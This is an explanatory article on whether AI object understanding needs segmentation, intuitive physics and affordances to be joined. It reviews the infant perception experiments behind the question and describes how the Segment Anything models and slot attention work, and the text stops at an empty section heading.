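# Object understanding in AI: the case for joining segmentation, physical prediction and affordances

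## The argument and the three abilities it joins

Object understanding means being able to pick objects out of a scene, anticipate what they will do, and see how to use them. Adults do all three effortlessly, and many animals can do them to some degree. AI researchers have built systems for each ability, mostly in separate fields with separate tests. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), whose work spans cognitive science and AI, argue that this separation holds AI research back because the abilities depend on one another.

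Lifting a full mug of coffee off a saucer requires all three abilities. Suppose a robot has to do it, and the mug and saucer are the same white china. Its camera provides only a grid of coloured pixels. From these, the robot has to work out where the mug ends and the saucer begins, and that the handle belongs to the mug even though it sticks out to one side and catches the light differently. If it treats the mug and saucer as one object, it will plan to lift both.

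A robot can find the mug's boundary without knowing what will happen when it lifts the mug. The handle and the hidden far side will rise with the rest of the mug, and the saucer will stay where it is. If the mug starts moving suddenly, the coffee will lag behind and slop over the rim. Where to take hold depends on the robot as much as on the mug. Fingers fit through the handle, while a suction cup needs a smooth patch of the side. A gripper that opens only four centimetres can pinch the rim or the handle but cannot close around the body.

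### The abilities and how researchers measure them

Segmentation divides an image or video into regions, each representing one object, part or surface. The pixels assigned to one object or part are its mask, so the breakfast scene might yield separate masks for the mug, the saucer and the coffee. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper from Meta, presents a model that takes a short noun phrase or an example picture from the user and returns a mask and a separate identity for every matching object.

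The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that either covers. Suppose the mug occupies 90 pixels and the predicted mask also has 90, of which 80 fall on the mug. Together the two masks cover 90 + 90 − 80 = 100 pixels, so the IoU is 80/100, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. Because IoU depends only on pixel counts, a mask that misses ten pixels of rim and a mask that misses ten pixels of handle can both score 0.8, though the second is much worse for a robot reaching for the handle.

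Object behaviour covers the regular ways in which objects move, persist, and support, contain or strike one another. Intuitive physics is the set of everyday, non-scientific expectations that a person, an animal or a machine has about this behaviour. A few principles can explain much of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2020) start from the obstruction principle, which is that a solid object's surface stops other solid objects from passing through it. The idea of a container follows from this principle, and so does the idea of support, given that things fall unless something stops them. A saucer supports a mug by blocking its fall, and the mug keeps coffee in place in much the same way.

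Neither a baby nor a video model can report what it expects, so researchers measure surprise. In a violation-of-expectation test, the observer sees a possible event and a matched impossible one, say a mug that comes to rest on a saucer and a mug that sinks through it. Developmental psychologists time how long infants look at each and treat longer looking as surprise; *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how machine-learning researchers carried the method over by computing a surprise score from a model's outputs. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, give the score in its simplest form:

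S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

E is the model's average prediction error on a video. The model takes in the opening frames and predicts an encoding of the later ones. The error is the distance between that prediction and the encoding of the actual later frames. A positive S counts as a correct answer.

Because S is based on an average over the whole frame, a model can earn a positive S from a difference in a part of the picture that has nothing to do with the impossible event. Xu and Cai checked for this in V-JEPA, a family of video-prediction models from Meta, by recomputing the error over only the patches where the violation was visible. For one version, which they had trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the whole-frame and local scores gave opposite results on 43 of 150 video pairs. The model passed only on the whole-frame score in 19 of those pairs, and only on the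 local score in the other 24. The experimenters used object masks to find the right patches, so their check on the model's physics relied on segmentation, whether or not the model itself segmented objects.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of a world model, which requires both latent states and a transition model. Latent states are facts about the environment that the agent cannot observe directly. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any learned model that predicts how a scene will change, with or without an action as input. The V-JEPA models in the surprise tests are world models only in this loose sense. A model without actions can predict that coffee in a moving mug will slop, but an agent cannot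 use it to compare a slow lift with a quick one before making either.

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for an agent with a given body and skills. The object's name alone does not determine its affordances. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), they also depend on the object's geometry and current state, the surroundings, the agent's capabilities and the task. In an automated laboratory, the relevant affordance may be that a vessel still has room in it or that a valve can turn in its present state, which the labels "vessel" and "valve" don't show. Rutar and colleagues give the example of a spider, which can hide from a toad in an empty cup but could drown in a full one.

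Affordances also involve prediction. Pezzulo and colleagues treat them as elements of a predictive model of what the agent could do, and describe behaviour as a competition among affordances that depends on their expected outcomes. Some of those outcomes are further affordances, as when a monkey walks out along a branch to bring fruit within reach. A robot does something similar when it moves a teaspoon aside to clear a path to the handle. If this account is right, predicting an object's behaviour and seeing its uses already overlap.

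### The thesis of Rutar and colleagues

The argument has two parts, one about what principles of object behaviour require and the other about why segmentation is not enough for understanding. The first is that an agent must have at least some notion of a segmented surface to grasp a principle such as "unsupported things fall", because the principle applies to a scene only once some surface in it counts as a thing. The second is that a region cut out of an image, however cleanly, is not yet an understood object if it affords no action. On this view, an agent that saw no affordances might still segment perfectly well, but it would not understand what it had segmented.

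Rutar and colleagues cover this in a few hedged sentences and leave a full account of how the abilities interact outside the scope of their paper. They add that the influence runs in more than one direction: an infant who has learned how solid things move can use that knowledge to decide which surfaces belong together. Their claim about machines is stronger. They reason that if segmentation relies on knowledge of behaviour and on affordances, then a system needs all three. This conclusion depends heavily on the condition. Their earlier remark, that segmented units without affordances are not enough for understanding, is weaker than the claim that segmentation itself relies on affordances.

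Rutar and colleagues suspect that AI projects are narrow partly because different schools of psychology studied different abilities and seldom shared ideas. Gestalt psychology, which began in Germany early in the twentieth century, studied how the eye groups patches of a scene by cues such as similarity and good form. On this view, perception divides a scene into units before we reason about them. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke asked how infants expect moving things to behave, and came closer to the idea that we see something as an object because it behaves like one. Ecological psychology, the tradition of James Gibson, holds that perception serves action from the start and that an animal sees an object in terms of what it can do with it.

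The sharpest criticism in the argument is that modellers supply by hand the output of abilities they have not built. A program that predicts collisions, for example, may receive from its simulator a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Given the entry "mug, 400 grams, resting on saucer", such a program may predict very well what happens when the mug is lifted, but someone else has already worked out which parts of the world are the mug.

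This criticism is fair when people treat the result as object understanding or expect it to hold for camera images. It goes too far as a criticism of experimental method. Holding one thing fixed to study another is ordinary good practice, and a researcher who wants to know whether a network can learn collisions has every reason to give it objects that are already cleanly separated.

The argument is also slightly dated. Models like *SAM 3* can now produce the masks, so an engineer can connect a segmentation model to a predictor, and the predictor to a grasp planner, without anyone specifying the objects by hand. Whether that meets the demand depends on what counts as joining. Rutar and colleagues ask for functional integration, which means that each ability uses the output of the others within one system doing one task. A one-way chain meets half of this requirement, because later stages use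 the output of earlier ones but not the reverse. For example, if the segmentation model merges a mug and its saucer, and the saucer stays on the table when the robot lifts the mug, the camera images provide strong evidence that they are two objects. An integrated system would use that evidence to correct the mask, but a one-way chain has no way to return it to the segmentation model.

### Three things "need" can mean

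Saying that one ability needs another can mean different things, which require different evidence. The need may be conceptual, meaning that one ability makes no sense without the other. To expect the unsupported mug to fall, a person or system must have in mind the mug, or at least something distinct from the table and the air. Otherwise the expectation is about nothing. People settle claims like this by argument and counterexample, and benchmark scores have little bearing on them. The claim requires some way of singling out the mug, but not necessarily a pixel-accurate mask.

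One component can instead need another because it takes the other's output as input and fails without it. Engineers can check this by reading the design, or by removing the segmentation masks and seeing what happens, but the result applies only to that system. For example, a program that computes the paths of listed objects can't work without the list, but a network that predicts later frames from earlier ones doesn't take a list as input.

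A further, practical claim is that learning the abilities together works better than learning them separately. Testing this requires a controlled comparison in which both approaches get the same data and the same amount of training. The size of any gain could vary with the amount of data and the kind of object. For example, joint learning could help a lot with a thousand training videos but not with a million, or help with glass tumblers, whose edges are hard to see, but not with mugs.

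Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If joint training improves a robot's grasps, it does not follow that grasping presupposes segmentation. Training a network to caption photographs might likewise improve its masks, but that would not show that segmentation presupposes language. Removing the masks from a predictor designed to use them will break it, but a different predictor might work without them. Even a sound conceptual argument would not show that a system needs a segmentation module, because a network that learns from video alone might single out objects internally, in a form that no engineer planned.

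Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, draw a related distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. The other calculates the distance as ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and scores 76%. People who think understanding consists in performance (an ability-based account) will prefer the table. Those who think it consists in the right internal structure (a model-based account) will prefer the equation because, unlike the table, it represents how distance depends on time.

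How much argument the second half of the thesis needs depends on which account of understanding is chosen. If understanding a mug means dealing with mugs successfully across many situations, a system that can only outline mugs fails almost by definition. A model-based account still requires an argument that possible actions belong in the internal model, and that an accurate model of the mug's shape, weight and contents would leave something out. Chen and colleagues also insist on specifying which system a claim is about. Several separately trained models can form what they call a distributed system, in which no single model need have the understanding. Separate training therefore does not by itself rule out understanding in a chain of models. The lack of feedback in a one-way chain is the more serious objection.

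### Earlier versions of the argument

Much of this was in print by 2020, when Lucy Cheke, one of the 2025 group, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* with Shanahan, Crosby and Beyret. They argued that responding to an object as an object means being aware of what it affords simply because it takes up space and persists through time. Any object of a manageable size affords pushing, picking up and dropping, and any object might have something behind or underneath it. An animal shows this awareness when it promptly looks behind an unfamiliar object or turns it over. So do birds that drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach, because whatever they understand about water levels, they must first see that a new object can be carried and dropped.

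Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, often lacked this at the time. They could master complicated tasks in simulated rooms full of objects by exploiting correlations among pixels, but could not handle objects they had not met before. Shanahan and colleagues called segmentation "a step in the right direction" for solving this problem, since an agent that learns about regions needs less experience than one that learns about pixels. But they judged it insufficient because an outline doesn't capture an object's back, underside and inside, or the fact that it still exists when out of sight. This argument is the second half of the thesis, made five years earlier and in more detail.

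They were stricter than many later researchers about evidence. They gave little weight to success on a task the agent had practised, and wanted it to succeed on the first trial, or within a few, at a new task that shared only the underlying principle with its training. Their model was an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. Once the birds had learned to do this, the experimenters rearranged the tube so that the old habits no longer worked, and some of the rooks still solved it within a few trials.

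Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, reached a similar position from computer vision. They called functionality and physics, along with intent, causality and utility, the "dark matter" of vision because these don't appear in the pixels but together explain why a scene looks as it does. Vision research had concentrated on what is in an image and where, and they wanted it to address why and how as well. This is a bolder proposal than handing a finished segmentation to a physics program, because it makes physics and use part of vision itself. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) described object representations as linking perception, action and symbolic thought, since an agent can both act on objects and name them. They also saw a chance for engineers to reuse what a system has learned about one object elsewhere.

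Most of these arguments rely on analogies with animals, which have limits. Pezzulo and colleagues, who favour learning from biology, concede that nobody yet knows which features of biological world models are essential and which are accidents of evolution. In their account of the mammalian brain, the pathway that specifies possible actions is partly distinct from the one that recognises objects, and the recognition pathway helps to select among those actions. Brains therefore use these abilities together without running them all on the same circuit. This gives some support to engineers who would rather connect specialised parts than train one network to do everything, provided that the parts exchange what they find.

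## Does knowing how objects behave require segmented surfaces?

The first half of the thesis is that nobody can understand how objects behave without some notion of a segmented surface. The argument for it is short and concerns one principle, that solid things do not pass through each other.

1. The principle is about things. Spelled out, it states that if x and y are two different solid things, they never fill the same place at the same time.
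2. To apply it to a scene, an observer must take particular parts of the scene as x and y.
3. Taking part of a scene as one thing means segmenting a surface.
4. So an observer who applies the principle must already have segmented the scene.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. The principle is about two different things, so an observer who applies it needs to pick out units and tell one unit from two. If the observer takes the mug and saucer for a single thing, the principle has no bearing on whether the mug can sink into the saucer.

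Step 3 is weaker, because a person can pick out a mug without picking out a surface with edges, for example by its weight in the hand or as a dark shape with no definite outline across a dim room. The principle still applies to a mug picked out in either way. The word "already" in the conclusion is also doubtful, because it adds a claim about order. If a spoon seems to pass straight through the wall of a mug, a sensible observer will still assume that both are solid and decide that the wall has a slot in it or that the spoon went behind the mug. So the observer applies the principle while still working out what the things are, and it helps settle the question.

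Studying infants can help show whether segmentation or knowledge of how objects behave comes first. An adult who sees a mug as separate from its saucer may be doing so by recognising the mug, but infants have not yet learned most kinds of object. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, gives this as a reason for studying infants, because recognition does not yet hide whatever more general process divides up the scene.

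### Grouping by appearance and grouping by motion

The Gestalt psychologists held that people see the simplest and most regular arrangement that an image allows. They called this tendency Prägnanz, or good form, and Max Wertheimer and others developed more specific principles under it. People tend to group elements that lie close together (proximity), look alike (similarity), follow a line or smooth curve (good continuation), enclose a space (closure), mirror one another (symmetry), run parallel (parallelism) or move together (common fate). These principles can conflict. On the breakfast table, similarity leads people to group the white mug with the white saucer, but good continuation helps them see the two as separate, because the curve of the saucer's rim appears to continue behind the mug. According to Rutar and colleagues, experiments have not found any one principle to be essential,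 and some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others.

The Gestalt psychologists traced these tendencies to the nervous system rather than learning. If they were right, a baby should group by colour and alignment as soon as it can detect them. Empiricists such as Hermann von Helmholtz expected babies to see only the visible fragments at first, then learn which ones belong together by handling objects. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, designed an experiment that could distinguish between these views.

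Experimenters showed 16 infants of about four months a black rod, tilted 20 degrees from upright, with a tan block in front of its middle. The two visible ends slid from side to side together. The experimenters repeated the display until an infant's looking time over three trials had fallen to half its starting level, a loss of interest that psychologists call habituation. Then they removed the block and alternated between showing a complete rod and a rod with a ten-centimetre gap where the block had been. Habituated infants look longer at what seems new, so long looks at the broken rod would mean that they had seen the two ends as one connected object. Another 16 infants first saw a display in which only the top piece moved. Their looking times gave a baseline for how interesting each test rod was in itself.

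The infants who had seen the ends move together showed no new interest in the complete rod and looked much longer at the broken one. The baseline group looked about equally at both. For half the infants, the rod behind the block was two separate pieces, so they cannot have been responding to a glimpse of the middle.

This result is evidence against the empiricist view, at least at four months, but not against the Gestalt view, because motion, colour and alignment all favoured a single rod. Later versions separated these cues. In the experiments that Spelke reviews, infants saw a connected object just as strongly when the moving ends differed in colour and texture and made a lopsided shape. Motion up and down, or towards and away from the infant, worked as well as motion from side to side. When the object stood still, even one with a regular shape and a single colour, infants looked equally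 at the complete and broken versions, as though they had not settled on either. Adults who saw the same displays used appearance as well as motion. Poor eyesight is unlikely to explain why infants did not use appearance, since they can detect symmetry or aligned edges in some of these displays.

Infants use only some kinds of motion to tell whether the visible parts of an object are connected. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987), in *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, sat 16-week-olds in a chair that moved back and forth in an arc and showed them a rod whose middle was hidden. For some infants the rod stayed still, and its image shifted only because the infant was moving. For others the rod moved along with the chair, which cancelled the shift. Infants treated the ends as connected only when the rod itself moved, so they were using the motion of surfaces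 in space rather than the motion of patches in the image. If so, infants represent surfaces and their movements before they have divided those surfaces into objects.

When objects touch, an infant has to find where one ends and the next begins. In 1987 Kestenbaum, Termine and Spelke showed three-month-olds pairs of stationary objects that differed in colour, texture and shape and whose edges did not line up. The infants treated the objects as one when they touched and as two when a gap separated them, even if the gap was in depth. In related experiments, infants also saw two objects when one moved relative to the other, even though they stayed in contact.

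In *Gestalt relations and object perception*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993) extended this work to adults and older infants. They stacked discs of foam board into unfamiliar shapes about 17 centimetres tall. Some had one colour and a simple overall form, while others had a red half and a blue half and changed shape abruptly where the halves met. Twelve adults rated the shapes from +7 (a strong impression of one object) to −7 (a strong impression of two). The uniform shapes averaged 5.88 and the two-part shapes −4.59. The adults also expected the bottom of a two-part shape to stay on the table if someone lifted the top.

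Infants first became familiar with a shape standing on a small stage. They then watched a hand grasp its top and lift either the whole shape or only the upper half. A baseline group saw the end results without seeing the lift. The table shows the average share of looking time that went to the result in which the top had come away.

| Age | Uniform shape, after familiarisation | Uniform shape, baseline | Two-part shape, after familiarisation | Two-part shape, baseline |
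|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 months | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 9 months | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The three-month-olds looked at the break-up more than the baseline group did, and they looked no less when the shape had two parts than when it was uniform. They seem to have expected the red half to bring the blue half up with it. The older infants' results are less clear. When the five- and nine-month-olds were pooled, those who had seen a uniform shape showed a reliably stronger preference for the break-up than those who had seen a two-part shape, but the difference was not reliable at either age alone. The older infants as a whole also did not prefer the break-up more than their baseline group did. Even at nine months, they gave no clear sign of seeing a two-part shape as two objects.

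This change seems too slow to reflect the emergence of a single general tendency towards good form. Spelke and colleagues suggest that Gestalt effects may come partly from learning to recognise particular kinds of object. Consistent with this, infants treat a partly hidden photograph of a face as one connected thing at five months but not at four, and they do not treat a face-shaped nonsense form this way at either age. The claim that very young infants ignore appearance can be disputed, though. Rutar and colleagues cite work by Bhatt and Quinn that found sensitivity to proximity, connectedness and common region at three to four months.

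### Principles that fix both boundaries and behaviour

Spelke explains the infants' behaviour by supposing that they first form a map of the visible surfaces, which records how far away each point is and how it is moving. Two points that are neighbours in the image count as connected if they are also neighbours in depth and remain so as they move. Four principles then divide the map into objects:

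- Cohesion: two points lie on the same object only if a path of connected points links them.
- Boundedness: two points lie on different objects only if no such path links them.
- Rigidity: observers interpret objects as keeping their size and shape whenever they can, so two surfaces with different rigid motions count as two bodies.
- No action at a distance: observers interpret separated objects as moving independently whenever they can, so two surfaces that move rigidly together count as connected unless a gap is visible.

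Cohesion and boundedness together imply that two points are on the same object if and only if a path of connected points links them. Cohesion guarantees a path between points on the same object, and boundedness rules one out between points on different objects. Finding the objects therefore means finding the connected pieces of the map. With the rod, the block hides the stretch where a path might run, so these two principles cannot determine whether the visible ends belong to one object. The principle of no action at a distance decides it, because ends that move together are probably joined.

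Solidity, the principle in the opening argument, follows from the same rules. No boundary can separate a point from itself, so two different objects cannot share a surface point. If people also represent at most one surface point at each location in space, as Spelke assumes, then two objects cannot be in the same place at once or pass through each other. On this account, the rule for telling one object from two already contains solidity, so an observer does not add it as separate knowledge after segmenting. Spelke (1994) later organised the principles differently, grouping them under cohesion, continuity and contact, and placing solidity under continuity.

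There is some direct evidence that expectations about motion determine how many objects infants see. In one experiment, four-month-olds watched an object go behind a screen. After a pause, an object came out from behind a second screen, though nothing had crossed the open space between the screens. Infants who had habituated to this event later looked longer at a single object than baseline infants did, which suggests that they had seen the event as involving two objects. Other infants saw an object cross the open space, and their preferences did not differ from baseline. The evidence that infants see two objects when the path is broken is therefore stronger than the evidence that they see one object when it is unbroken.

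Adults can use much richer knowledge to infer hidden boundaries. Kellman and Spelke discuss a picture of musicians in which a seated player's jacket covers the place where the back of a chair meets its seat. A viewer who knows that a chair back needs support can infer that the back and seat must join behind the jacket, and that the jacket need not be attached to either. Rutar and colleagues claim that infants also use what they know about how objects behave to segment a scene, but they cite no study for this.

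The four principles do not divide a scene completely. They cannot separate a horse from a rider moving with it, or a mug from the saucer under it. But they do narrow the options for whatever process recognises horses and mugs. For instance, no familiar object could consist of the horse's moving leg and the still ground beneath it, so that process need not test the combination.

### Seeing an object without its outline

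Rutar and colleagues also describe a more radical view, that people perceive objects entirely by analysing moving surfaces that behave in object-like ways, and that static grouping is neither necessary nor sufficient. They credit this view to a philosopher they call "Matosa", but the article in their reference list is Matthen's *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* (2021), which defends a more moderate view.

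Matthen uses the term "object-seeing" for visual experience that prompts a reaction suited to a solid thing. A driver brakes for a car that pulls out ahead, but not for the shadow of a cloud. In object-seeing, we see the thing as having a colour and shape, which usually move with it. It seems to occupy a definite place, to have a back, and to be something we could touch or grasp. Its parts also act together, as when a dog's head bobs over its bowl and the movement carries through to its haunches.

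A region of the visual field can be marked off from its surroundings, which Matthen calls visual segregation, without looking fully like a solid body. Shadows, filmed dogs and migraine auras are examples. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) describe how shadows break the rules that bodies follow. Shadows blend when they meet, split when they pass from one surface to another, and move with an object that may be some distance away.

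A flock of geese is a harder case for the opening argument. People readily see the birds as a group, but as Matthen remarks, nobody would be surprised to see a crow fly through the flock. An observer can therefore pick out a unit correctly and still be wrong to expect it to be solid. The observer has to know which units are bodies as well as where they are.

To show that segregation is not necessary either, Matthen imagines a white sheet of paper with large blue dots. A thin white sheet lies on top, with holes that match the dots exactly, so the two look like one spotted sheet. When the top sheet slides, it cuts off all the dots at once and in the same direction. The viewer now sees two sheets, although the outline of the lower one is still hidden. In a more familiar example, people see a dog behind a fence without seeing its outline.

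Both examples are evidence against requiring a visible outline, but they are compatible with segmentation in Spelke's sense because the viewer still divides the scene into units. With the spotted sheets, Matthen attributes this division to relative motion, the cue that infants use. He also grants that visual segregation may be the most important way people identify bodies, and he doesn't limit object perception to things that move. Learned skill can also help viewers pick out an object. For example, a well-known high-contrast picture looks like random patches until the viewer finds the Dalmatian in it.

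Infants can pick out objects without seeing any surface. Spelke describes an experiment in which four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth, without touching the space between the rings. Infants whose rings moved only as a pair later looked longer at a display of separate rings, and infants whose rings moved independently looked longer at connected ones. They had evidently judged by feel whether they were holding one object or two. These infants are a counterexample to the thesis if "segmented surface" means a region of an image, but not if it means any unit that the observer has told apart from others.

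In reply to the radical view, Rutar and colleagues say they think accounts based on behaviour and motion better explain how people see camouflaged animals or waves, while grouping cues better explain the initial stages of building up a scene. A moth on matching bark is invisible while it keeps still, because its colour and texture don't set it apart, and becomes visible only while it flutters its wings. When a red bowl touches a blue jug in a still scene, there is no motion to help, so adults rely on colour and shape.

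This works where only one kind of cue is available, but both are often present and can conflict. Spelke points out that when what looked like one simple body splits and its parts move apart, adults see the parts as separate, whatever their colours and forms. Motion overrides the other cues in this case, so the two accounts are not simply about different things. Rutar and colleagues also tentatively suggest that behavioural accounts concern top-down processes, in which knowledge shapes perception, while Gestalt accounts concern bottom-up ones. That fits poorly with the infant results, in which infants group by motion before they know much about particular objects.

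### Whether the dependence is circular

If segmentation draws on expectations about how objects behave, and those expectations apply only to objects the observer has already picked out, a beginner seems unable to start. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler used a similar puzzle to argue that grouping could not be learned, since a child cannot find out what objects are generally like without first perceiving some.

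Spelke proposes that infants start by grouping surfaces that move together. When someone lifts a mug, its body and handle move as one connected surface while the table stays still. An infant who groups by motion can then notice that the mug has a smooth contour and much the same colour all over. After many such episodes, the infant can use smooth contours and uniform colour to find objects when nothing moves. The infant may also learn what mugs look like and recognise the next one standing still. That helps with a white mug on a white saucer, where grouping by colour would treat the two as one object.

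Infants use motion by three or four months and gradually begin to use appearance from about five months, which fits this account. But these experiments compared infants of different ages, and did not follow individual children to see whether they learn a cue from moving objects and then use it on still ones. Rutar and colleagues outline a similar progression from coarse to detailed models of objects, and say it has not yet been tested empirically.

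Researchers also disagree about where grouping by motion comes from. Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants may have an inherent conception of what an object is, but their subjects had already had four months of visual experience. Newborns given the same kind of test treated a complete rod as novel, as if they had seen only the visible pieces, but they might not have noticed that the rod lay behind the block. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Newborn infants' perception of partly occluded objects*, therefore gave newborns a display with several cues to the rod's completeness, and still found no sign that they perceived it as one object. This is good evidence against a fully working ability at birth, though an innate ability could still need time to mature or depend on better depth perception.

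Those who favour learning need a different starting point. *Origins of object concepts in infancy* (2023) argues that young infants need a combination of cues to perceive unity or persistence behind an occluder, and that perceptual gains over the first six months probably underlie later principles about objects. *The development of contour processing*, a review, reports that infants perceive a hidden object's unity better when the occluder is narrow, so common motion is not the only factor. In *Learning to perceive object unity*, Mareschal and Johnson (2002) simulated such learning with two connectionist models, a kind of simple neural network. Both models could detect motion and other cues from the outset, so they did not learn entirely from scratch. The dispute stems from a disagreement about how much information a newborn's experience contains. Nativists assume that it is too sparse and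 noisy to teach a baby to see without rich innate structure, as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains.

Both accounts avoid circularity because surfaces and their motions come before objects in each. It is harder to tell whether grouping by motion already involves knowledge about objects, because infants would show the same looking times in the rod experiment whether their visual system merely joined whatever moves together or they believed that objects do not act on each other at a distance. Jusczyk (1999) considered an even more general mechanism that detects any synchronous change, including common motion. If infants had such a mechanism, they could perceive the rod's unity without using any principle about how bodies move. Spelke favours a closer link with physical knowledge because infants seem to follow the same principles when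 they predict where a hidden object will go, but she presents the link only as a possibility.

The argument from solidity therefore does not show that segmentation must be finished first, and the infant evidence suggests that segmentation and knowledge of how objects behave develop together from a rough start. That start depends on seeing things move. A learner given only still photographs would need to get its first boundaries another way, for example from outlines drawn by people.

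## What segmentation models find and what their masks leave out

Most segmentation models learn largely from still photographs. Some engineers train them on outlines that people drew or approved. Others provide no outlines and train a network to rebuild each image from a few separate codes, hoping that each code will come to represent one object.

### Masks from clicks and words

Meta's Segment Anything models learn from human outlines. The user gives a prompt, such as a click on the mug or a box around it, and the model returns a mask. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built the first version from three parts:

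1. An image encoder, which is a large neural network, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers about one patch and its surroundings. This step is slow but runs only once per picture.
2. A prompt encoder turns the click or box into vectors that record where it is and, for a click, whether it marks something to include or to leave out.
3. A small mask decoder combines the prompt vectors with the image features, updating each in the light of the other, and gives every location a probability of belonging to the object. Once the image features exist, a new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

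A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A model with a single output would average the possible masks and match none of them, so Mintun and colleagues had the decoder produce three. Three are usually enough, because nested objects seldom go deeper than whole, part and subpart. During training, only the best of the three masks counted towards the error, so the other two could cover other readings of the click. The model also estimates the IoU of each mask so that a program can rank them.

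No large collection of masks existed to train on, so the team made one. Professional annotators clicked on objects and corrected the model's masks with a brush and eraser, starting with the most prominent objects. The team suggested that they mark things they could name or describe. As the team retrained the model on this work, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. Annotators then received pictures with the model's confident masks already filled in and added whatever was missing. These two stages produced 10.2 million masks. Finally, a program prompted the model with a 32 × 32 grid of points on each of 11 million photographs and kept the 1.1 billion masks that were confident and stable. No person drew those masks, but the model had learned what to outline from masks that people had drawn or corrected.

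SAM 2 extended the method to video, and SAM 3 added text prompts. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a move from spatial interaction to semantic inference, since accuracy now depends on how well the model connects words with regions. SAM 3 first estimates the probability that the named object is anywhere in the image. It then scores how well each candidate region matches the name, assuming the object is present, and multiplies the two numbers to get the region's final score. If "saucer" gets 0.9 for presence and a region gets 0.8 for matching, the region's final score is 0.72.

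Human approval also shaped the training data for SAM 3. Annotators accepted or rejected each proposed mask and checked whether the model had missed any object matching the given phrase. Meta then trained language models on these judgments to make the same checks, which roughly doubled the output and left people to correct the difficult cases.

On Meta's own test of word prompts, SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier model and an estimated 72.8 for people. The score combines the quality of the masks with how well the model detects whether the named object is present. Meta also tested the models on 37 datasets using clicks as prompts, and the table gives the average IoU from those tests, multiplied by 100.

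| Model | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 1 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

SAM 3 scores 19 points higher with five clicks than with one. It beats SAM 2.1 by less than one point with five clicks and does no better with one. Some of the extra clicks fix ragged edges. Others presumably show which of several things the user meant, and no improvement to the network could make that clear from a single click.

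The newest release, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (March 2026), mainly improves speed. It can track up to 16 objects in a video in one pass through the network, whereas SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each object. For videos with a medium number of objects, this raises the rate from 16 to 32 frames per second on a single H100 processor.

### Slots that compete for an image

Slot attention needs no outlines. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, start with N feature vectors x from an image encoder, one for each location in the picture, and K vectors s called slots, which begin as random draws from one shared distribution. Three learned linear maps, k, q and v, convert features and slots to a common length D. The method then repeats the following calculation, usually for three rounds:

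Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ

uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

M measures how well location i matches slot j. The second line is a softmax over the slots, which turns each location's scores into shares that add up to 1. If a patch of the mug scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, A gets e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88 of the patch, and B gets 0.12. The slots compete because one can gain a larger share of a patch only if the others lose some. In the more common form of attention, the softmax runs over the locations instead, so every slot could take the same patch in full.

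The third and fourth lines compute each slot's update, which is an average of the pat

features weighted by the slot's shares. Suppose the picture has only one other patch, on the saucer, with the shares reversed. Slot A's update is then 0.88 of the mug patch's features plus 0.12 of the saucer patch's. In the last line, a small recurrent network called a GRU combines this update with the slot's previous contents. Slot A now resembles the mug more closely, so it gets a larger share of the mug in the next round. Locatello and colleagues compare the process to k-means clustering, in which points join the nearest centre and each centre then moves to the middle of its points.

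A decoder allows the system to train without labels. It turns each slot into a picture and a mask, then blends these into one image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original. That difference doesn't measure whether slots match objects, but slots still come to represent objects because each has limited capacity, and one compact, uniform region is easier to encode than pieces of several.

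This works very well on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. It scored 98.8 on one such set, CLEVR6, where 100 is perfect agreement with the true objects and 0 is chance. Photographs are harder. A later method, DINOSAUR, works better on them by rebuilding the features of a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels. Its slots can still split an object, because the designer fixes the number of slots in advance and a picture with few objects leaves some spare.

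*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by merging slots whose attention overlaps heavily. Its metric, mean best overlap, is the average IoU between each true object and the predicted mask that fits it best. On a standard set of photographs, merging slots during training raised DINOSAUR's score from 44.0 to 47.8 out of 100. Even with this gain, the masks still fit poorly on average.

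### Comparing slots with masks

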